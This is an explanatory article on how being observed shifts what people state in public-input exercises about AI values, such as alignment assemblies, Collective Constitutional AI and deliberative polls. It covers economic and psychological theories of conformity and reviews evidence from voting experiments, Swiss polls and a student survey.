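# Audience effects in public deliberation about the values of AI systems

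## What are these exercises, and what is an audience effect?

In public-input exercises on AI, developers, governments or civic groups ask members of the public how AI systems should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, has run several since February 2023. Its staff argued in *Alignment Assemblies* (2023) that relatively few people develop generative AI, yet a single product can affect millions of people. They did not want labs and governments to answer the resulting questions alone.

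Participants in these exercises often give answers that other people can see or hear. They speak at a table with a moderator, type a sentence that strangers will vote on, or fill in a form that someone at the company may read. An audience effect is a change in what a person states that is caused by who can see or hear it, rather than by new information or arguments. The worry is that people drift toward a respectable position, meaning the answer they expect their audience to approve of. An organiser who wanted to know what people value would then learn, in part, what they are comfortable saying in front of others.

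### Three formats

An alignment assembly is a process for gathering public input on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project began running them in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the name refers to both a goal, aligning AI with collective values, and a process, assembling a varied group of people to discuss what they need, hope for and fear. Many assemblies use Polis, an open-source website where participants mark short statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add statements for others to judge. The organisers then give a partner the list of statements with the support for each. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists partners including OpenAI, for a ranking of the AI risks that most concern the US public, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, for advice on generative AI policy. Polis exercises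 can be quite small, such as the one covered in the Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026), where 61 people at a meeting in Oxford cast 551 votes on 20 statements.

A public-input constitution is a written list of principles for training an AI model, drawn from statements and votes by members of the public. In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults to vote on rules for a chatbot and to propose any they found missing. The organisers kept the statements that found agreement across different groups of voters, reworded them as instructions and trained a model on the result (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants voted on one another's statements but did not discuss them. This format overlaps with the first, because "assembly" refers to the process and "constitution" to its product.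 The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the project as one pilot of the assembly idea.

The deliberative poll is much older. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, came up with it in 1988. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, and then typically spends a weekend in small groups with trained moderators, putting questions to experts and politicians. At the end, participants answer the original questions again individually, without having to agree as a group. The result is the change in opinion, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* treats as the conclusion the wider public would reach if it had the same chance to inform itself. A recent example is the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025 with 202 participants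 from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. It dealt with a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, so it concerned the regulation of AI more than the character of a chatbot.

### What counts as an audience effect

Take one participant and one question. Her private answer is what she states when she believes no one can link the answer to her. Her visible answer is what she states when she believes an audience can. The audience effect is the gap between them:

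audience effect = visible answer − private answer, for the same information and the same arguments.

Suppose she would rate a proposed rule 4 out of 10 on a form that she thinks nobody can trace, and 7 out of 10 in front of her discussion group, having heard the same case for and against it both times. The audience effect is 3 points. With votes the same subtraction works on percentages: the share who agree when others can see, minus the share who agree when nobody can. (Nobody can answer a question for the first time twice, so in practice a researcher would compare two similar groups of people.)

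The condition about information and arguments matters because stated opinions also change for several other reasons, and a before-and-after comparison doesn't separate them. The Stanford lab lists a 2007 deliberative poll in Sofia on policy toward Bulgaria's Roma minority. The share of participants who agreed that the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% before the discussions to 21% afterwards. These figures alone don't show why it fell.

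Some participants may have learned from the briefing materials or an expert how separate neighbourhoods work out in practice, and others may have been convinced by an argument at their table. Learning and persuasion of this kind are what a deliberative poll is for. The percentage could also fall without anyone changing an answer. If the first figure covers everyone the pollsters reached and the second covers only those who attended the weekend, people with hostile views may have stayed at home. Finally, some participants may have kept their old opinion but changed their answer because they noticed that the room disliked it. Only this last case is an audience effect, and the two percentages are not enough to distinguish it from the others. Another result from the same poll is a reason not to assume it: agreement that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%, whereas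 pressure to be polite would be expected to lower it.

In group discussion, one person's audience effect can also change another person's private answer. Suppose a man keeps an unpopular argument to himself because of who is listening. His silence is an audience effect. The woman beside him never hears the argument, so she later fills in a private form differently than she would have if he had spoken. By the definition above, her answer contains no audience effect, since she states what she thinks given what she heard. A private questionnaire after the discussion protects her answer from the people watching, but it doesn't restore the argument she missed.

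A participant can show an audience effect without lying. She might press "pass" on a statement she has a clear view about, soften a sentence before submitting it, or submit nothing. The most extreme form is preference falsification, which means stating a preference one does not hold because of the social reactions one expects. The definition of an audience effect requires only a difference between the private answer and the one given to an audience, and leaves open which is correct and which an AI developer ought to use.

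### Anonymity, secrecy and confidentiality

Organisers have several ways to shield participants, and everyday speech tends to run them together under "anonymous".

Anonymity means that the audience sees the statement but does not know who made it. In the 2023 constitution exercise, for example, Huang and colleagues collected no names and identified participants only by a random number. Voters could read a proposed rule and vote against it, but they could not tell who had written it.

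With secrecy, the audience does not see the individual's answer. In a polling booth, for example, officials know who voted and later publish a total, but nobody can tell from the total how any one person voted. Strictly speaking, a ballot is secret only if the voter could not prove her choice to someone else even if she wanted to. A ballot filled in at the kitchen table in front of her family does not meet that standard, and neither does an online form on a shared screen.

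Confidentiality is a promise by someone who can link answers to people not to disclose that link. For example, a survey firm might keep a name beside each completed questionnaire but promise to release only totals. Organisers who want to track how one person's opinions changed over a weekend need some link of this kind, because they have to know that the first and last forms came from the same person.

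Under confidentiality, the organisers are still an audience, so a confidential answer is not quite private by the definition used here. This could matter a good deal if the organiser is the company whose product is under discussion. In every case, the effect depends on what the participant believes, so perfect anonymity that she does not trust will change her answers less than a sloppy arrangement she has never questioned.

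### Where an audience can enter

An exercise can be private at one stage and exposed at the next, so it helps to go through the stages in order.

- Writing a statement. On Polis a participant's sentence goes to other participants for a vote, and a moderator may read it first. In an assembly with OpenAI, the Collective Intelligence Project's staff rephrased or deleted some entries that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to act on. A writer who expects this has two audiences before the first vote comes in.
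- Speaking in a group. This is the most exposed point. The others have a face, a voice and often a name to attach to the opinion, and they can react on the spot.
- Voting. A raised hand is visible to the whole room. A click on a phone may be visible to nobody, or only to whoever runs the database, and a participant may not know which.
- Answering a questionnaire. Fellow participants usually see nothing here, but the organisers might. Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, describe a deliberative poll with three questionnaires: one at the initial interview, another on arrival and a third later on. Someone may well answer an interviewer differently from a sheet of paper.
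- Publication of the record. Broadcasters often show parts of a deliberative poll on television, live or edited. After the 2023 exercise the developer linked to the raw voting report and the data from Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post of October that year. Publication comes last, but it can affect everything before it, since a participant who expects a camera or a public file has that wider audience in mind from the start.

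### Which position is respectable?

The respectable position is whatever the audience seems likely to approve of, and audiences disagree. In the 2023 constitution exercise, for example, one statement was "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", and another was that the AI "should protect free speech and not engage in censorship", even when the content may be harmful or offensive. The organisers wrote both as part of a set of 21 "seed" statements that gave the first voters something to respond to, and they tagged both in their notes as potentially controversial. Neither is among the 75 principles of the final constitution.

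A participant can privately agree with both statements without contradiction. At a workshop organised by a disability-rights charity, she will probably endorse the first readily but may hedge on the second, because she expects some of the people around her to have been subjected to offensive content. At a meeting of a free-speech society, she will probably find the second easy to endorse but may hesitate over the first in case it sounds like a demand for special treatment. Her visible answers to both statements could therefore differ between the two meetings, in opposite directions, even though her private answers are the same.

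So audience effects have no built-in political lean. To predict the direction of an effect, an analyst has to know whom the participant had in mind. A single exercise can have several possible audiences, such as the other participants, the moderator, the civic group, the AI company, and the journalists who may write about it afterwards, and they may approve of different answers. For someone typing alone at home, the audience is partly imagined, which makes the direction even harder to predict.

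### From a stated value to a training instruction

A public-input constitution is used more directly than an ordinary opinion survey, where a distorted answer makes a percentage in a report slightly wrong. The web page for the 2023 exercise told participants they were voting on rules "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior".

The training method, Constitutional AI, works roughly as follows. The organisers reword a public statement such as "AI should be respectful" as the instruction "Choose the response that is most respectful". A grader, itself an AI model, is given a prompt and two possible responses and picks the one that better fits the instruction. Over many comparisons, the chatbot learns to produce the kind of response that the grader picks. Nobody asks the voters afterwards whether they meant the statement or who was present when they made it.

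According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the appeal of a constitution is that the public can read it, understand which values go into a model and argue about them. The paper adds that the collective version involves a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose would govern. Because of audience effects, a reader can't tell from the text whether the winning principles would also have won in private. Counting many votes does not necessarily solve this. Errors tend to cancel out in a large group if people misstate their views at random, but not if people share an idea of what the audience wants, because they will then err in the same direction.

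It is less certain how strongly any one principle shapes the finished model. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and evaluate such constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model follows a specific principle in its constitution, and Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct measure of this. In the other two formats, participants' answers influence AI systems less directly. A deliberative poll produces percentages that a legislator or a company may or may not act on, and the Collective Intelligence Project's staff wrote in 2023 that most participatory processes, including their own until then, were advisory and created little accountability.

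## Why would being seen change what people say?

Economists, psychologists and political theorists have each tried to answer this question, mostly without AI in mind. Their explanations overlap a good deal. They differ most over whether participants return to their old answers once the audience has gone or have come to believe the new ones.

### Wanting to look good

The simplest explanation is that people care what others think of them. *A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) models people who want both consumption and social status, where status depends on what others believe about a person's underlying dispositions. Observers can't see these dispositions, so they infer them from behaviour. A participant who says that a chatbot should help anyone with anything is therefore also giving the other participants evidence about herself. In the model, people follow their own tastes when status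 matters little to them, but once it matters enough, many conform to one rigid standard even though their tastes still differ.

In Bernheim's model, people want to seem close to the mainstream. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, by the economists Bénabou and Tirole, instead assumes that they want to seem as altruistic as possible. In a discussion about AI, an audience that likes the mainstream would pull strict and permissive participants toward the middle, while one that admires altruism would pull everyone in the same direction.

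Leaving out material rewards and simplifying the notation, a person in Bénabou and Tirole's model chooses how much to contribute to a good cause, *a*, so as to maximise

g·a − C(a) + x·k·E(g | a)

Here g is how much she cares about the cause, and C(a) is what she gives up by contributing. E(g | a) is what observers conclude about g after seeing a, and k is how much their conclusion matters to her. The factor x is visibility, which covers the chance that someone sees the act, how many people hear of it and how long the record lasts. When x is zero, the last term disappears. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier used this dependence on visibility to detect image concern in an experiment, and concluded that image concern is an important part of why people behave generously.

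Additional publicity eventually adds less and less pressure. If people differ in how much they care about their image, observers suspect that a very public good deed is mostly for show and give less credit for it. In one version of the model, the extra contribution that publicity brings eventually grows only with the cube root of visibility, so an act has to become eight times as visible for the effect to double. If answers behave like contributions, adding a television camera to a room that is already full may have less effect than an organiser would fear.

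A refusal also looks worse when few other people refuse. Observers conclude that the holdouts must be unusually selfish, so waverers join the majority to avoid that suspicion. Two similar groups can therefore end up with different standards of what is acceptable.

Bénabou and Tirole allow the observer to be the person herself, looking back on what she did. They cite an anonymous survey in which about 1,300 people ranked what mattered to them in a car, putting environmental performance near the top and social status near the bottom. When asked what their neighbours or average compatriots truly wanted, they roughly reversed the order. So someone can give a self-flattering answer even when nobody else will see it. That flattery is not an audience effect, and a secret questionnaire would not remove it.

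### Hiding a view, and hiding how common it is

The economist Timur Kuran asked how the same social pressure affects what people in a group know about each other's views. In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he called the preference a person conveys to others her public preference. Other people see only this public preference, and they use it to judge how common a view is before deciding whether to risk voicing it themselves.

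Suppose all ten people at a table privately object to a proposed rule for a chatbot, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. The first will speak without hearing any objections, the second needs to hear one, the third two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first person objects, which prompts the second, and so on until all ten have objected. Now suppose the first person also needs to hear one objection. Nobody speaks, and the moderator records no opposition, even though the private opinions are the same as before. Each person leaves thinking she was the only one with an objection.

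Living Economics, in a summary of Kuran's work, calls such a list of minimum numbers a threshold sequence. His main historical case is the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. According to his paper on them, *Now out of Never* (online 2011), people who concealed their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. The governments looked invincible, but open opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear.

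The history fits the theory, but it is a weaker test than an experiment would be, because nobody recorded people's thresholds before the events and it is easy to find thresholds that fit afterwards. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing the book, noted that Kuran applies the idea to communism, caste in India and affirmative action in the United States, but that the formal model is less prominent in those chapters.

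In Kuran's account, when a view disappears from public talk, private opinion eventually moves against it as well. Living Economics gives the example of someone who has never heard that women should have the same education as men and may never think of it. The man in the previous section who kept his unpopular argument to himself had this effect on a small scale, since the woman beside him formed her opinion without hearing it.

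### Having to answer for an opinion

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean expecting to have to justify one's views to someone. Its effect depends on whether the speaker knows what that person thinks. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this with 325 subjects on four issues: affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty.

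The experimenters told one group that nobody could trace their answers and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. The other subjects expected to explain their opinions to another person in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person, while others heard that he or she was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Half of all subjects wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, with these results:

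| Expected listener | Average position (1 to 7, higher is more liberal) | Complexity of written thoughts (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.80 | 1.56 |
| Someone of unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 |

People who knew their listener's politics shifted their positions toward the listener's, while those who did not know barely shifted but thought in more complex ways. The complexity score measures how many separate considerations someone takes into account and how far they connect them. Calling the death penalty barbaric and saying nothing more scores 1, while wanting it for some crimes but worrying about executing the innocent scores 3. People who did not know their listener's politics averaged 2.05, which is a modest improvement but does not indicate deep reflection.

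The other half of the subjects rated the policies first and wrote down their thoughts afterwards. Their shift toward the listener's views was too small to be statistically significant. Their thinking also became simpler when they expected to justify themselves to a liberal or to someone of unknown views, apparently because they were defending a position they had already taken.

Tetlock and colleagues concluded that subjects had tried to see the issue as their listener would, and had adopted some of that view themselves. The researchers had expected something close to a reflex, but a reflex of politeness should not need several minutes of preparation, as this shift did. The subjects' notes also support this conclusion. Those expecting a liberal listener wrote down fewer conservative thoughts (0.49 per issue, against 0.78 for those expecting nobody), although the experimenters had promised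 that the notes were untraceable. Adjusting for what people had written made the shift smaller but did not eliminate it, so it was probably partly a real change in thinking and partly a performance for the listener. We don't know how much of the change would have lasted, since nobody asked the subjects again in private.

The subjects were mostly liberal, and the researchers suspected that this made them less willing to move right for a conservative listener. If so, the subjects were responding to two audiences, the person they expected to meet and the people around them.

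Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock later reviewed the research and found that accountability encourages careful thought only under narrow conditions. People have to learn that they will answer to someone before they form an opinion, and they must not know what that person wants to hear. Researchers writing in The Atlantic said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. An assembly might meet both conditions on its first morning, when strangers face an unfamiliar question, but by the second day the participants know one another's opinions and can tell what their listeners want to hear.

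### Giving reasons that others can accept

In a discussion, the audience hears a person's reasons as well as her position, and the political theorist Jon Elster built his argument on this. He observed that people who pursue their own interest often present their demands as matters of principle, which pushes them to hide that interest behind an impartial argument. He called the good this can do "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

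An illustrator might want image generators to stop imitating living artists because she is losing commissions. In front of an assembly, she is more likely to say that a culture needs artists who can earn a living. Setälä (2019) explains that even a thoroughly selfish speaker has reason to do this, because a normative argument has to use terms that everyone involved can accept if it is to be effective. Saying that she would earn more gives the other participants no reason to agree with her.

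The substitution can change what she asks for as well as how she asks for it. After appealing to artists' livelihoods, she would look inconsistent if she opposed a rule that protected photographers, or one that helped her competitors more than her. A principle that happened to benefit only her would make people suspicious. She may therefore have to support something a little broader than she wanted.

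The first part of Elster's thesis doesn't require a speaker to change her mind, but the second part is that she may. Someone who keeps giving public-spirited reasons may come to believe them, either because it is uncomfortable to keep saying things she doesn't believe or because the reasons are good and repeating them has made her consider them. This is a psychological claim, and it doesn't follow from the first part, since politicians can recite principles for decades without any visible effect on their conduct.

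Elster's view of the audience depends on what politics is for. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) describes a family of theories in which the decisive political act is the individual and secret vote, and the aim is a compromise between people's existing interests. On that view, an audience can only distort people's existing preferences. If politics is instead a forum where people revise their preferences, being seen could be part of how they do so, though the revised answers may not be better.

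### A worked model

A small formula makes some of these ideas easier to compare. Let v be a person's private position on a scale from 0 to 1, and let n be the position she thinks her audience approves of. She reports a number r. Departing from her own view costs her (r − v)², and departing from the audience's view costs her w(r − n)², where w is the weight of being seen. She picks the r that makes the total as small as possible:

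(r − v)² + w(r − n)²

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives 2(r − v) + 2w(r − n) = 0. Collecting the terms in r gives r(1 + w) = v + wn, and therefore

r = (v + wn) / (1 + w)

Suppose a person's own view is v = 0.3 and her audience approves of n = 0.9. If she gives the audience's approval a weight of w = 0.5, she reports (0.3 + 0.45) / 1.5 = 0.5. This is a third of the way from her own view to the audience's, because w / (1 + w) = 1/3. If nobody can see her, w = 0 and she reports 0.3.

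If two more participants join, with private answers of 0 and 0.6 and the same w and idea of the audience, the three private answers are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the public answers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The average moves toward n, from 0.3 to 0.5. The gap between the lowest and highest answers is divided by 1 + w, shrinking from 0.6 to 0.4, and the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. The participants stay in the same order, but a vote can still come out differently. If an organiser counts answers of 0.5 or more as agreement, one participant agrees in private and two agree in public.

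If participants cannot guess n and their guesses have no common direction, some will guess high and others low, so individual answers may move while the average stays roughly where it was. The spread need not shrink by a factor of 1 + w, because the different guesses add variation. If everybody played safe and aimed for the middle of the scale, however, the average would drift there.

The model is a teaching device, not an estimate. It assumes that the audience's pull is equally strong in both directions, which apparently was not true in the 1989 experiment. If subjects placed the liberal listener at 7 and the conservative one at 1, w has to be about 0.46 to reproduce the shift toward the liberal and about 0.13 to reproduce the shift toward the conservative.

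It also leaves out much of what the theories describe. In Bernheim's model, people conform only when status is important enough, while here any w above zero shifts everyone's answer a little. Kuran's participants infer n from what others have said so far, so n can change during a meeting. It also fits votes poorly, because a yes-or-no vote can't take a value in between. In *Public Voting and Prosocial Behavior*, Morton and Ou instead assumed that a share of voters always pick the option that benefits the group, and that this share rises when others can see the votes, so some people switch completely and the rest don't change.

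The formula also leaves out silence and abstention, which can produce the same pattern. If the participant at 0 says nothing and the other two answer truthfully, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.45 and the gap halves, although nobody has misreported anything. An organiser therefore has to count the people who passed or stayed quiet before attributing a narrow spread to polite exaggeration. Finally, the formula holds v fixed, so it doesn't account for people changing their minds.

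### Telling the mechanisms apart

Participants' later private answers are the most informative evidence. An organiser could ask each participant privately before the discussion, record what she says during it, and ask her privately again some weeks later. A comparison group would hear the same arguments but answer unobserved, so that ordinary learning isn't mistaken for an effect of the audience. If the woman who went from 0.3 to 0.5 in public is back at 0.3 on the later form, she shifted for the audience. If she is still at 0.5 and the comparison group has stayed at 0.3, something about being seen changed her mind.

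Under both image concern and Kuran's preference falsification, we would expect people to return to their old answer, at least in the short run. To separate the two explanations, the organiser could announce the secret totals and then ask for visible answers again. People who kept quiet because they thought they were alone should now speak up. People who were trying to please the moderator or the AI company have no reason to change their answers, unless the totals also alter what they think the moderator wants.

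The second part of Elster's thesis requires a lasting shift in opinion, but other things can cause one. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people remember their actions better than their motives and may judge their own character by what they did. A participant who supported a rule mainly to look kind could later conclude that she must care about it. To help distinguish the two explanations, an experiment could have one group vote by raising hands without giving reasons and another defend its votes aloud. A lasting change in only the second group would support Elster's explanation, while the same lasting change in both groups would make self-perception more likely.

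The effects of accountability are easiest to recognise in how participants reason. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts distinguishes what people say they think from how they actually think, and an organiser would need to record both. Participants who don't know their audience's views can be expected to mention more considerations on both sides, without shifting as a group in any direction. Once they learn what the audience thinks, their answers should move toward that view. People who committed to a position before they knew of any audience should mostly defend it.

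Kuran's slow effect can still distort the results of the later private test. A participant who never heard the case against the respectable position may sincerely move toward it, and their answers on the form would look the same as if good reasons had changed their mind.

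## How much do votes and survey answers change when others can see them?

The effect of an audience is easier to isolate when people don't deliberate. If participants can't talk, their answers can't depend on which arguments they hear, so a difference between secret and public answers probably comes from being seen. Morton and Ou ran a voting experiment without discussion to test John Stuart Mill's complaint that the secret ballot lets people vote selfishly at the expense of the public good.

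### Ten voters with money at stake

Each session had ten students, six of them "A voters" and four "B voters", who could vote for party A or party B at a cost of $2, or abstain. The winning party determined what everyone earned. To pick the winner, a student drew one ballot from a box, so every vote improved its party's chances. Under the secret ballot, not even the experimenters knew who had voted for which party. Under public voting, the students decided at the same time, then revealed their choices one by one and could not change them. Students could not communicate. They were paid for only one of their 24 elections, picked at random.

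There were three types of election, with these earnings:

| Election type | A voter, if A wins | A voter, if B wins | B voter, if A wins | B voter, if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | $20 | $5 | $5 | $20 |
| Equal | $25 | $20 | $5 | $20 |
| Unequal | $25 | $18 | $5 | $23 |

In both the equal and unequal elections, party B is the prosocial choice, because its victory raises the group's total earnings from $170 to $200 and leaves nobody with only $5. Party A's voters have a selfish reason to oppose it, since they each lose $5 if B wins an equal election and $7 if it wins an unequal one. In the unequal election, they also end up poorer than the people they helped. Morton and Ou therefore expected A voters to be more generous in the equal elections.

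In the unequal elections, A voters chose party B 38% of the time in public and about 12% of the time in secret. In the equal elections, they did so 6% of the time under both systems.

The outcomes followed the same pattern. In the unequal elections, public voting lowered party A's chance of winning from 53% to 26% and raised party B's by the same 27 percentage points. The outcome barely changed in the equal and control elections. The abstract presents the 27-point gain as a general result of public voting, but it occurred only in the unequal elections.

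A voters who switched sides account for most of party B's gain when votes were public, but being seen also affected who voted. In the unequal elections, B voters abstained 42% of the time in secret and only 3% in public. We can estimate from the published rates that the changed behaviour of A voters alone would have cut party A's chance of winning from about 51% to 31%, and that higher turnout among B voters lowered it further to about 25%. B voters had no selfish vote to hide, because the generous option also paid them best. One A voter who had voted for B reported abstaining more often in secret "because I didn't have to prove that I was being generous".

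The audience did not always raise turnout, however. In one pair of sessions, the equal elections continued for sixteen rounds, and during the last eight, A voters abstained 75% of the time when voting was public and 56% when it was secret. Abstaining lets an A voter avoid both paying for generosity and being seen voting selfishly.

### How far to trust the 38%

The 38% comes from only twelve students, the A voters among the twenty in the main public sessions. Each voted in eight unequal elections, making 96 choices in total, so one consistently altruistic student could account for eight of them. The significance tests treat repeated choices by one student as independent, because the procedures that protected secrecy also prevented the researchers from following individual students.

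The unequal elections also always came last, after the same ten people had watched one another vote sixteen times. By then each group may have developed its own idea of decent behaviour, so the difference between 6% and 38% might have little to do with the payoffs.

Morton and Ou ran other sessions in which the type of election, the students' roles and the size of the majority changed from round to round. In these sessions, students with a selfish reason to vote for the other party chose the prosocial party 15% of the time in public and 4% in secret. In another experiment, 60 students voted both publicly and secretly in equal elections, and A voters chose party B 8% of the time in public and 4% in secret. I would not put much weight on any one of these figures, but public voting usually made people somewhat more generous, and an increase of 26 points looks like the upper end.

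Conformity may explain some of the public votes better than generosity does. In the sessions with changing roles, some voters stood to gain from the prosocial party but were in the minority. They voted against it about 9% of the time in public and never in secret. These votes went against both their own interest and the group's, so they most likely wanted to side with the majority. This did not happen in the sessions with fixed roles, and Morton and Ou do not consider the finding robust.

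The researchers also tested which audience mattered. In two sessions, the experimenters could see every vote but the other students could not. A voters in these sessions chose party B in only 1% of their unequal-election decisions, compared with 8% under the strictest secret ballot, so they were apparently more generous in public because other students could see their votes. This is mildly reassuring for organisers who rely on confidentiality, although these experimenters had no stake in the result.

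When students could choose the system for the remaining elections by secret ballot, 33% of A voters chose public voting. Some had seen party A win more often when votes were public, but a good number chose it even when their own experience suggested it would cost them money.

### Swiss voters on the telephone

Switzerland offers an unusually good comparison from real elections, which can't be controlled like this. Its citizens vote on policies several times a year, and within two or three weeks of each federal vote, interviewers phone about 1,000 eligible voters and ask how they voted. Funk's *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies* compares these answers with the official results of 184 federal votes held between 1987 and 2007.

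The interviewers promise anonymity, but they have dialled the person's number and hear her answer. So the comparison is roughly between a form people fill in alone and a question a stranger asks them aloud. The ballot isn't perfectly secret either, since many Swiss voters fill it in at home.

Funk subtracted the official "yes" share from the "yes" share among respondents who said they had voted. The gap averaged 4.7 percentage points, apparently ignoring direction. Only a little over half of the respondents said they had voted. With 550 such people per survey, sampling error would produce an average gap of nearly 2 points even if everyone told the truth. For about a third of the votes, the gap was too large for sampling error to explain.

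The direction of the gaps is more informative than the average. A positive number in this table means the telephone survey overstated support. The last column shows the gap after Funk adjusted the samples to match the population in age, religion and education.

| Aim of the proposals | Number of votes | Gap (points) | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make immigration easier | 3 | +12.2 | +8.0 |
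| Rights for gay couples, sexual rights for teenagers | 2 | +8.5 | +5.4 |
| Gender equality | 3 | +6.7 | +5.5 |
| International integration | 9 | +5.6 | +2.2 |
| Oppose nuclear energy | 4 | +5.2 | +4.8 |
| Protect the environment | 23 | +3.6 | +2.5 |
| Liberalise health care | 5 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Restrict immigration | 8 | −5.1 | −2.9 |

The two immigration rows are the most convincing evidence, because the survey overstated support for pro-immigration proposals but understated support for restrictions. If respondents had simply tended to say yes to interviewers, it would have overstated support for both. The gaps for health care and gender equality are not statistically distinguishable from zero. For gender equality, this may only be because there were few votes and they differed widely.

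Across all topics, the gap was 4.9 points higher for proposals that the main left-wing party supported than for those it opposed. Funk calls this a liberal bias and attributes it to a wish to seem politically correct. The respectable position for a Swiss voter talking to an interviewer was apparently left-leaning.

### Lying, forgetting or not picking up

The largest gap concerned a law to improve conditions for working mothers. In the survey, 72% of self-declared voters said they had supported it, but only 55% of actual voters had done so. At least two quite different explanations would produce these numbers:

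- If the survey reached a perfect cross-section of voters, 17 out of every 45 people who had voted no must have told the interviewer that they had voted yes. That is more than a third of the opponents.
- If everyone told the truth, people who had voted yes must have been about twice as likely as opponents to take part in the survey and reveal their vote.

Only lying to the interviewer is clearly an audience effect. Refusing a survey out of embarrassment about one's answer would also count, but people may equally well refuse because they are busy or dislike pollsters. Only 25% to 48% of the people contacted took part in the surveys from 1998 onwards, so those who took part could differ considerably from those who didn't. Adjusting for age, religion and education can't fix this if people who refuse hold different opinions from otherwise similar people who take part.

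The share of respondents who said they had voted was also higher than official turnout, by 15 points on average. Voters may be more willing to answer surveys about voting, which would not be a problem here, but some people who stayed at home probably claimed to have voted. They then had to invent a vote, and there is no real ballot to compare it with. Funk found that surveys that overstated turnout more did not have larger gaps between survey answers and ballot results, which is some evidence that false claims of voting are not the main cause of those gaps.

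People may also forget how they voted. Swiss voters often decide several questions on one day, and some respondents will have mixed them up. If 5% of voters remember the opposite of what they did, a proposal that got 30% of the vote will get 32% in the survey. Random mistakes like these pull every result toward 50%. Among equally popular proposals, they would not favour the left, but Funk still found a left-right difference of 4.8 points after controlling for the official result.

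Two of Funk's tests bear more directly on whether people misreported. One compares votes that respondents considered important for the country with the rest. The liberal bias was about 5 points larger for important votes, and close to zero for unimportant ones. A general reluctance to answer the phone seems unlikely to produce this pattern. When the comparison is limited to votes held on the same day, so that the respondents are the same people, the difference is about 4 points and not statistically significant.

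The other test relies on respondents already knowing the result. Funk looked at proposals that a respondent's favourite party had told its supporters to reject. Respondents were much more likely to report having voted yes if the proposal had passed. Popular proposals attract more defectors, but even among votes that ended between 45% and 55%, the difference was about 14 points. Funk considers this hard to explain by anything other than lying. I think mistaken memory is a reasonable alternative, since people may sincerely remember having been on the winning side. The estimate for these close votes is also quite uncertain.

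The Swiss data show more clearly where telephone answers differ from ballots than why they differ. The audience effect probably accounts for some of the 5 to 12 point gap on the most sensitive topics, and for little or nothing on topics such as health care.

### Students who thought their names might be attached

An experiment can avoid bias from who answers the phone by randomly assigning people to a private or a public condition. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2021) did this with an online survey at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The planned sample was about 300 students, who rated their agreement with 15 statements from 0 to 10.

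Ten of the statements were sensitive, on topics such as reparations for slavery, preferred pronouns and the removal of Confederate statues. The other five were placebos, which students were unlikely to find embarrassing. Braghieri had asked a separate group of students beforehand which answers were socially acceptable on campus. This is an advantage over Funk's data because it identifies the acceptable answers before anyone looks at the results.

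In the private condition, students read that about 200 other students would see only combined results and that nobody, including the researchers, would connect answers to identities. In the public condition, they read that the other students would see individual answers, and that they didn't need to type their names because the laboratory's system already had them. The researchers removed all identities before sharing anything, so the public condition relied on implying that students could be identified.

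Answers to the sensitive statements were 0.24 standard deviations (about half a point on the 0-to-10 scale) closer to the acceptable end in the public condition. Answers to nine of the ten statements shifted in that direction. The largest shifts were on statements about Halloween costumes that might seem culturally insensitive and the importance of racial microaggressions on campus. Answers to the placebo statements did not shift significantly.

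The half-point shift is about a quarter of the difference between the private answers of liberal students and those of moderates and conservatives. A shift of that size could matter on a yes-or-no question. Braghieri also asked in an open question whether it is acceptable for students to disrupt a controversial speaker's lecture. About 30% found this acceptable in private, and being in the public condition raised the share by about 10 percentage points. A response that contained the phrase "freedom of speech" was five times as likely to come from the private condition as from the public one.

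Liberal students changed their answers much less than moderates and conservatives did. As a result, the gap between the two groups was about one and a half times as large in private as in public, and the public answers made the campus look more united than it was.

The formula from the previous section, r = (v + wn) / (1 + w), can reproduce this pattern. It implies that a gap between two groups shrinks by a factor of 1 + w in public, so a factor of 1.5 gives w = 0.5. If the two groups are equally large and start 2 points apart, an average shift of half a point means that liberals moved by about 0.17 points and the others by about 0.83. The position that students thought their audience approved of, n, would then be about half a point beyond the liberals' average private answer. This does not test the formula, because two unknowns can always be fitted to two results, but it shows how an audience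 can have a modest average effect while changing dissenters' answers quite a lot.

### When a listener can correct for the audience

Public answers lose information about private views when people differ in how much they care about the audience. If some students add two points in public and others add none, a public 7 could be a private 7 or a private 5, and a listener can't tell which. If every student instead added exactly one point, the average would shift, but a listener who knew about the shift could subtract it and recover each private answer.

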